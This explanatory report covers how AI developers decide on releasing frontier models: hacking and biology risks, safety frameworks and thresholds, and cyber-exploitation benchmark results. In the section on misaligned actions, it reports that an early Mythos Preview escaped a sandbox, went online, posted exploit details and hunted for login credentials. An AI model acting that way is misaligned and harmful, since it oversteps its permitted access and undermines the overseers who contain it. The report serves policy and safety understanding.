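# How coding, cybersecurity and biology risks decide which AI models are released widely

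## What does it mean to hold back a release over one capability?

Companies that train the most capable AI models test them for dangerous skills before release. A worrying result in one area, usually hacking or biology, can lead them to limit who gets a model and what it will do, even when the model is otherwise ready for sale. For this reason, in June 2026 the US company Anthropic released what it calls "the same underlying model" under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with filters that send requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of firms that defend computer networks or run infrastructure, with the hacking filters lifted.

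Holding back a release over one capability usually means selling the model but limiting who can use that capability. Anthropic, for example, withheld a few capabilities from most of its customers and sold them the rest.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The developer is the company that trains such a model and decides whether and how to release it. This decision is hard because the skills involved are dual use, meaning they can be used to protect or to harm. An engineer who wants to fix a flaw in a program may send the model the same request as a criminal who wants to break in through it. Developers respond with safeguards, which are any measures that lower the chance of harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or checking who holds an account. The filters on Fable 5 are classifiers,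 separate automatic systems that judge whether a request, an answer or an action is dangerous.

Broad release means making a model available to the general public or to any paying customer. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a few users first, then to more as evidence and safeguards allow. An open-weight model has trained parameters (the numbers that encode what it learned) that anyone can download, run and alter.

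### The range of choices

Under the tightest restrictions, a developer keeps the model for its own staff, and even that can be too permissive. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a model built for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored access in limited form.

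A developer can also limit access to named partners. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, through an initiative called Project Glasswing. The partners included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, and over 40 further organisations got access so they could secure critical software. Everyone else had to wait, and *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that external researchers could use only public models. A developer can reach more people through a programme, usually called trusted access, in which professionals apply and the developer checks who they are and what they do. By mid-2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI offered vetted security professionals less restricted versions of their public models.

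A developer can release a model broadly with blocks, as with Fable 5, or without them. A model without blocks for one risk may still have them for another. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model on general sale, had no safeguard that blocked hacking requests, but Anthropic had long run classifiers against a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The least restrictive option is to publish the model's weights.

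Unless a developer publishes a model's weights, the model stays on servers the developer controls, and the developer can reverse its decision to release it. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after launch and later restored it. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a host can still monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke access and discontinue the model after release. A developer loses these powers over any downloaded copy. The downloader can also remove the safeguards cheaply. Toh and Jain cite Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing.

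Even a hosted release is not fully reversible. A user who has obtained a working attack keeps it after the developer closes the account. Competitors can also collect a hosted model's answers in bulk and train their own model on them, which is known as distillation. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to catch such attempts too. The weights can also leak, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes. Stability AI planned to offer a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days.

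A developer that is unsure about a model's risks has a reason to restrict access at first, because it can widen access later if tests go well but cannot recall published weights if they go badly.

### Why hacking and biology, and where coding comes in

Most of the information a frontier model can provide would help a wrongdoer only a little, because it is also easy to find online. Developers care about uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Anthropic says it singles out hacking and biology because its newest models could give malicious actors help in causing serious harm that they could not get elsewhere. The models can find software flaws and write exploits, which are programs or methods that use a flaw to break into or damage a system. They can also carry out several other steps of an attack, which makes attacks easier and cheaper. Because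 attacks are profitable, Anthropic expects determined attempts at jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help its safeguards were meant to block.

The biology case rests more on what the skill could lead to. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using candidates whose measured properties had not been published. Anthropic had not trained its models for this task, but they still beat specialised protein models. Companies developing gene therapies want this skill, but Anthropic worries that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The test covered one of the simpler traits of a simple virus, so the result is evidence of where the capability is heading but falls well short of showing that the model could help build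 a weapon. Anthropic still blocked most biology and chemistry requests on Fable 5, and admitted that the block was broader than it would like.

A developer can accept that kind of block in a general product. Anthropic's early data showed that over 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered a classifier of any kind, although the loss falls heavily on the scientists who make up part of the remainder. Blocking coding would be harder to accept because many customers pay for it. Coding accounted for 35% of use on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, in February 2026, according to The Decoder's report on the company's usage study. Anthropic (2026) adds that coding work was moving from the chat service into automated workflows using the model's programming interface, so the chat figure probably understates the total. These figures cover only Anthropic's users, but for that company, at least, a model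 that could not write software would hardly be worth releasing.

Hacking depends on the same skill. A model has to read code closely to find a flaw, then write more code to exploit it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, while Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to.

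People disagree about how Claude Mythos Preview became skilled at hacking. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that UK AISI tested a second developer's model in the same month, found it about level with Mythos Preview on expert tasks (71.4% against 68.6%), and raised the possibility that hacking skill is a by-product of more general gains. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) instead guesses, from outside the company, that Anthropic trained for the skill directly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Two developers reaching the same level within weeks fits the by-product account, but it would also fit both having trained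 for the skill directly.

If hacking skill comes only from deliberate training, a developer can leave that training out and sell the model to anyone. But if models get better at hacking whenever they get better at programming, a developer who wants a better programming model has to accept the hacking skill too, and then stop most customers from using it.

### Two routes to harm

Blocks and customer checks address the danger of a malicious user. The other danger is a misaligned action, a harmful or unauthorised act that the model takes without a user wanting it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* also distinguishes human misuse from misaligned AI.

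Examples of the second kind appeared during Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview, before any outsider had access. Anthropic described them in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. According to The Decoder, an early version escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), reached the internet and posted details of its exploit on public websites. In another incident, the model searched running processes for login credentials to messaging services.

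Vetting users does little to prevent a model's own unwanted actions. A bank with honest staff and a legitimate use for the model is as exposed to them as anyone else, and so is the developer, as OpenAI learned from its long-running model. Better training, close monitoring of what the model does, and limits on the systems it can reach are more useful. The split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 does not remove this risk either, since both names refer to the same model. Anthropic reports that its automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8, and expects the same of Fable 5. How reassuring a low rate is depends on how much harm the model could do when it goes wrong. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, but still warned partners not to leave it unsupervised where its actions could cause harm that is hard to undo.

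Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that policymakers have focused too much on how Mythos could be misused and should attend to loss of control. They have a point about hacking in particular, because the skill that lets a criminal break into a network is also the skill a model would need to break out of one. A single test result is therefore evidence about both risks.

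### History: from GPT-2 to the first safety frameworks

The first prominent case of a developer withholding a language model was over its ability to write, rather than any skill in hacking or biology. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, and published only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the next two sizes in May and August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

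OpenAI used the nine months for research. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes agreements with four universities and institutes that studied the model before its full release. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The largest model scored 6.91 and the next size down 6.72, and OpenAI cited the small gap as a reason to release the largest model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also monitored online forums and found discussion of spam and phishing but "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

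Meanwhile, students at Brown University had built and published a similar model, partly to show that they could. OpenAI conceded that motivated people could replicate such models whatever it decided. Solaiman and colleagues also found the partnerships slow to arrange because each had to be negotiated separately. They suggested vetting participants once, then giving them several models on the same terms. Trusted access programmes now work in a broadly similar way.

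Reactions to GPT-2's gradual release were lukewarm at the time. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Others called it a publicity stunt. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company who had worked on the release, objected. He thought the gradual release had been right given the information available, and warned against demanding overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone may slow down (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). The lack of misuse doesn't settle this disagreement, because it was harder to see in early 2019 than it is now that GPT-2 was too weak to do much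 damage.

Mythos Preview was the first model in seven years that a major developer declared too dangerous for the public, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. Some critics repeated the charge of hype. There was more to examine this time, including thousands of reported software flaws and a test by a government institute, though the same article quotes security experts who considered the advance real but the alarm excessive.

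In the years between, developers mostly hosted their models and controlled how people used them. Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) gave the practice its name and rationale. He argued that software is both information people can copy and a tool they can use. A developer who controls only the information faces a bad choice, because a user who knows enough to run the model for good ends also knows enough to run it for bad ones. When the developer hosts the model, people can use it without ever holding the file. The developer can then set rules on use and stop users from altering or reproducing the model to get round them. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, which OpenAI offered to approved users through a web interface.

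Solaiman's 2023 paper arranged the release options on a six-level scale, from fully closed to fully open, and tracked where developers had placed their models. She found that after GPT-2, closed or limited access became more common for language models, especially large ones from big companies. She also noted that closed release concentrates power in a few firms and makes it harder for outsiders to study the models.

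Developers have tried to set rules for choosing among release options by publishing safety frameworks, policies that set out their thresholds, tests and safeguards. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous skill, set in advance, that trigger required safeguards. The companies have revised their frameworks repeatedly. By July 2026, when *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) cited them, Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.3 and Google DeepMind's version 3.1.

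## What do developers commit to when a model crosses a threshold?

Developers commit to having protections in place, usually before they release the model and sometimes during training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post introducing the company's 2026 rewrite of the policy, describes the original idea as an if-then commitment. If a model's biology skills could help someone create a dangerous weapon, the company should add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The company itself usually judges whether the safeguards are strict enough, and it can rewrite the commitment.

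### From threat model to release

The frameworks use different terms, but the reasoning is much the same. For the danger that a model helps an amateur make a known biological weapon, it goes roughly like this:

1. The developer writes a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and how. Here, someone with a science degree but no weapons experience obtains a known pathogen, grows it and releases it.
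2. It sets a threshold, here enough uplift to make such an attack much more likely to succeed.
3. It tests whether the model can give that much help.
4. If the model can, the developer has to meet a safeguard standard, such as filters that resist jailbreaks and security that stops thieves from copying the weights.
5. It judges how much risk remains with those safeguards working.
6. It releases the model, limits access to it or holds it back.

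Developers rarely write down in advance how much remaining risk they will accept, so a lot depends on the judgement they make just before release.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's thresholds come from the version of its framework published in April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework in August 2026, but OpenAI still used the 2025 definition of its top cybersecurity level when it assessed its Astra model that September. The framework tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). OpenAI tracks an area only if the potential harm is severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

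OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels for each area. A High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical model could create unprecedented ones.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find zero-days (software flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them. A model is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

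In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices with a basic technical background in the field meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the worst agents on the US government's list. It is also Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could engineer and produce a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved.

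The fixed date makes the High threshold stricter than it may look. If OpenAI compared each new model with what was already on the market, its models could become much more capable in small steps without any single one seeming to add much.

Before releasing a model that crosses the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model that crosses the Critical threshold, it also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the safeguards must both prevent misuse and catch misaligned actions, including those inside the company.

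The 2025 text did not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need, but it required OpenAI to halt further development until it had worked them out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the revision, raised this gap and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI set out many of the controls in August 2026, when it already had a model that might be Critical. They included isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitoring of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI paused internal work that did not yet meet them. Settling these requirements earlier would have been better, because a company with a valuable model waiting has a reason to prefer requirements it can meet quickly.

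OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. A safety committee of the board oversees the process and can reverse the decision. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has also required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the advisory group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear how many reach it.

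OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Models at the time were ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic did not yet define the higher levels.

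The second version, in October 2024, redefined "ASL-3" as a set of safeguards and used separate capability thresholds to determine when a model needed them. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes two thresholds, one for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for autonomous AI research.

Version 3, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months. It also separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. Two concern weapons, and Anthropic's system cards call them CB-1 and CB-2:

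- CB-1 covers non-novel weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
- CB-2 covers novel weapons, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if it can stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier. With its help, a well-funded team could design and deploy such a weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

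For models that reach CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. For models that reach CB-2, it promises protections at least as strong across a wider range of uses, and it will share the most worrying routes to a weapon with policymakers.

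Anthropic's advice to the industry on CB-2 is more demanding: even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Anthropic expects to continuously meet the standard it recommends to the industry for CB-1, but it doesn't guarantee this and makes no such prediction for CB-2.

Another threshold concerns misaligned AI systems that organisations rely on heavily and that could sabotage important work. A model crosses the last threshold, for automated research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts this threshold as met if it sees or expects two normal years of AI progress in one year, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. For example, if effective computing power normally grew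 9-fold in a year, it would instead grow about 81-fold.

None of the four thresholds is for cybersecurity. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public largely because of its hacking skill, but the policy did not require it to. Anthropic's separate compliance framework for legal duties, such as those under California's AI safety law SB 53, does cover cyberattacks.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and any resulting decisions on development or release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. If the case for going ahead rests heavily on the claim that rivals' models are already causing the risk, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

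### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, staff identify the ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum skills it would need to do so. Version 3.0 of the company's framework, from September 2025, has levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and AI research. A model reaches the cyber level if it helps attackers enough that they could cause severe additional harm. It reaches the weapons level if it gives similar help to people with low to medium resources.

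Google DeepMind's tests also have an alert threshold below each critical level, to give staff time to prepare. Once a model reaches a critical level, staff write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A company governance body must approve the safety case before general release. For the AI research levels, the company also reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use.

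Meta's framework of February 2025 covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of the catastrophes Meta describes, Meta rates it High and does not release it until mitigations reduce the risk. If the model would uniquely enable the catastrophe, Meta rates it Critical and stops development. By this definition, a model is not Critical if a rival's model also makes the catastrophe possible.

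xAI's framework of August 2025 relies more on measuring how well the safeguards work. The company aims for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests about biological and chemical weapons. Outsiders can check a number like that more easily than a judgement about uplift. But a refusal rate doesn't show how much harm the answers that get through could do, and that grows as models improve.

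| Developer and threshold | Before release | During development | Who decides | If competitors go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe harm | Security controls; for cybersecurity, also safeguards against misaligned actions | Chief executive or delegate, on staff advice; a board committee can reverse | May lower requirements, under conditions |
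| OpenAI: Critical | As for High, to a stricter standard | Safeguards throughout; a halt until OpenAI has specified them | As for High | As for High |
| Anthropic: CB-1 and CB-2 | ASL-3 protections or stronger, over more uses for CB-2 | Security against theft; no general duty to pause | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Plans to keep its protections whatever others do |
| Anthropic: automated research | Risk Reports with outside review | Full logging of critical AI development work, security research, alignment tests | As above; board and trust must approve if the case rests on rivals' risks | Promises delay only if clearly ahead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards |
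| Google DeepMind: critical capability levels | An approved safety case | For AI research levels, a safety case before large-scale internal use | Internal governance body | Said in February 2025 that adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar rules |
| Meta: High and Critical | No release of a High model until the risk falls | Stops work on a Critical model | Senior decision-makers | Critical applies only to harm the model uniquely enables |

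### When a developer cannot rule a threshold out

Tests seldom prove that a model has crossed a threshold. Nobody can ask volunteers to build a real weapon, and a poor score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. Developers therefore often apply the safeguards unless they can show that the model is still below the threshold.

In October 2024, Anthropic changed its policy to require a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Under that requirement, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, although it had not concluded that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. OpenAI followed the same reasoning with Astra, tightening its controls on August 7, 2026, when it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability. On September 1, it confirmed that Astra was Critical.

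Under the rule, some harmless models get expensive safeguards, and their users face unnecessary refusals. That seems a fair tradeoff when the alternative is to wait for proof that may come from an actual attack. But the rule only works if the developer is willing to admit that it is unsure.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for models that capable.

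In November, the testing organisation METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared in a share prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected of future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic had given the opposite answer for its newest released model alone, "though this assessment is uncertain", in a system card dated one day before the prospectus. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the pace of the company's research. Still, a threshold is not a reliable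 trigger if a company and its reviewers can disagree for months about whether it has been crossed.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, reduces them, and governs the process.

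Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing score on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would have scored 75% and the median was 20%. Rules about who makes decisions and who checks those decisions don't depend on unsolved science, so companies could adopt many of them now.

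Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them, and hedged commitments to major steps like pausing development with phrases such as "may consider". Stelling and colleagues also found that several developers measure their risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards fall across the industry.

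The scores have limits. Aviation had decades of accidents to learn from, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field. They graded companies' written promises, which may differ from what the companies do, and Anthropic's 34% predates version 3. But the wording of these promises has started to matter legally. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. If a company promises only to "consider" a pause, it is hard to prove that it broke the promise, so the law may encourage vague promises unless regulators also demand specific commitments.

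### The dropped pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. However, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

In version 3, Anthropic replaced the pledge with narrower promises about "highly capable" models, those past the automated research threshold. If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lapses if it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model also has strong safeguards, it promises to delay until its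 own are at least as good. Anthropic has not promised to wait if a competitor is close behind with weak safeguards.

Critics think that last case is the one that matters. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, included version 3 in a list of reasons to doubt the company because it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. The blogger thezvi reproduces the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, with part of a reply by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei listed costly decisions the company had made, including the delay of Mythos and very strict biology filters. These decisions are evidence that the company sometimes puts safety before revenue, but they don't replace the pledge, because a pledge is meant to bind the company when it would rather not act.

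Anthropic's main defence is that the danger to the public depends on every developer's models. If one company pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen when it wrote the policy, but considered it likely enough to prepare for. It can still pause whenever it chooses, as it did in the autumn of 2026, when it delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

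The disagreement is largely about how competitors behave. Anthropic's argument holds if competitors would continue at about the same speed whatever Anthropic did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He still wants to slow down, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

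The critic thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic, by racing to stay ahead, pushes its competitors to race too. Amodei partly agrees, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He also believes that rivals copy Anthropic's good safety practices, especially when job candidates say they chose the company because of those practices. This is only weak evidence that rivals would copy a pause, because adopting a new testing procedure is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up several months of progress.

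The research organisation GovAI takes a position between the two in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The preference for honesty seems right if Anthropic would have broken its old pledge under pressure. Nobody can now find out, because the company withdrew the pledge before it had to choose whether to keep it.

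Anthropic's new promise to delay when clearly ahead came much closer to applying in November 2026, when the company declared that it had met the automated research threshold. The promise still depends on clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Anthropic decides whether it has that evidence, which will be hard to get while rivals keep their unreleased models secret.

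## When does coding skill count as a hacking risk?

Coding skill becomes a serious hacking risk when a model can turn flaws in well-protected software into working attacks with little human help. No single test measures this, so developers judge it from both scores on practice tasks and expert trials against real software.

### From a bug to an attack

Suppose a programmer asks a model why a program crashes when it opens certain files. The model reads the code, works out where the program might mishandle a file, builds a file that triggers the crash, and traces the cause. An attacker looking for a way in needs the same steps in the same order, and differs only in wanting an exploit at the end instead of a patch. If a developer made its model worse at the shared steps, it would also make the model worse at debugging, which is a large part of programming.

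Even the last step, writing a working exploit, has honest uses because it shows how serious a flaw is. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of OpenAI's Astra model trained for security research, identified 30 known flaws in the Firefox browser that were more severe than earlier reports had suggested, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Published patches can also help attackers by revealing flaws that remain in copies of the program that haven't been updated.

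A crash by itself usually gives an attacker little. To build an exploit, the attacker has to gain control of the program in stages, and the makers of browsers and operating systems add protections against each stage. Security engineers call software with many such protections "hardened". Attackers often have to combine several flaws into an "exploit chain" to get through it.

A whole attack takes longer still, because the attacker has to enter a network, move from one computer to another, gain more privileges, avoid detection, and reach the data or equipment that matters. A model can be good at one part and poor at another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) described GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's best model, as better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. OpenAI thought this gave defenders a chance to repair their systems first, but warned that the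 gap might narrow.

### What the tests measure

ExploitBench tests the middle of this process. Testers give the model a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it. The model only has to turn the flaw into an exploit, and it earns partial credit for each of 16 abilities it demonstrates on the way. If it runs its own code in any of five attempts, it gets full marks for that flaw.

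Astra scored 100% on all 41 flaws, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this result may have been inflated by contamination, the presence of the flaws in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different, later flaw, exploited that one, and ran its code.

OpenAI therefore built its own version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra ran its own code far more often than Sol did, while producing much less text. It also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. Astra couldn't have memorized those two, so this small test is better evidence of skill than the perfect score.

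ExploitGym is harder to pass. It uses 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system). The model again starts with a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but it gets no credit for partial progress. It must run code on a remote target and retrieve a secret string. A second AI model then checks that the first model used the intended flaw. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, up from 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber left about half the tasks unsolved, so the test can still measure differences between strong models.

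Other tests cover steps that ExploitBench and ExploitGym skip. In SEC-bench Pro, the model has to find a flaw from broad hints about where to look and what sort of error to expect. SRE-Bench removes the source code, so the model has to work out what a finished program does from the program itself. Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, runs FrontierCyber, which asks for unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench, which consists of long attacks with many steps. OpenAI published these results for its two models in September:

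| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Analyse programs without their source code, with four attempts at each | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in real products | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a long attack at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

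Irregular also estimated that each success with Astra cost about a third as much as with Sol, assuming the same price per unit of text. An attacker with a limited budget can try more targets when each attempt is cheaper.

Astra did not improve on Sol at evading detection. Its success rate in Irregular's shorter exercises was 52%, compared with Sol's 56% in July. Attackers need that skill to stay inside a well-monitored network, so Astra may be less dangerous there than one would expect from its scores for writing exploits.

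UK AISI tests something closer to a whole attack, a 32-step intrusion into a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 in May. OpenAI reports 7 of 10 for Sol and 2 of 10 for the older GPT-5.5, although another count for GPT-5.5 is 3 of 10. With ten attempts per model, a difference of one run means very little, but the overall rise since April is unlikely to be luck.

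Sol never completed UK AISI's other network, Doing Life, which has 23 steps and some extra security, such as antivirus software on every machine. Sol reached step 21 in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if someone had already given it access and told it to attack. The institute cautioned that real company networks are larger and more complicated than its simulations.

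### Why OpenAI rated Sol High and Astra Critical

The Critical level is for models that can attack hardened systems without human help. OpenAI tested whether Sol could do this by setting it to work on widely used, hardened software, including browsers, with a lot of computing power and several days for each project.

Sol found credible flaws in hardened software and sometimes gained limited control over the program. In one case it got further with a flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to crash the software. But it never produced a complete exploit, and OpenAI rated it High. OpenAI thought the main problem was judgement, because Sol was poor at deciding which leads deserved more work and at turning crashes into control.

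OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a browser and an operating system, and it succeeded where Sol had failed. The experts supervised it only to ensure safety and check its results, and could not suggest ideas or steer its research. Astra had the source code, common security tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (additional AI workers it could direct).

After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. According to OpenAI, the victim would only have had to open a web page file. Astra also needed less than 12 hours to find previously unknown flaws in the operating system and use them to go from an ordinary user account to full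 control of the machine.

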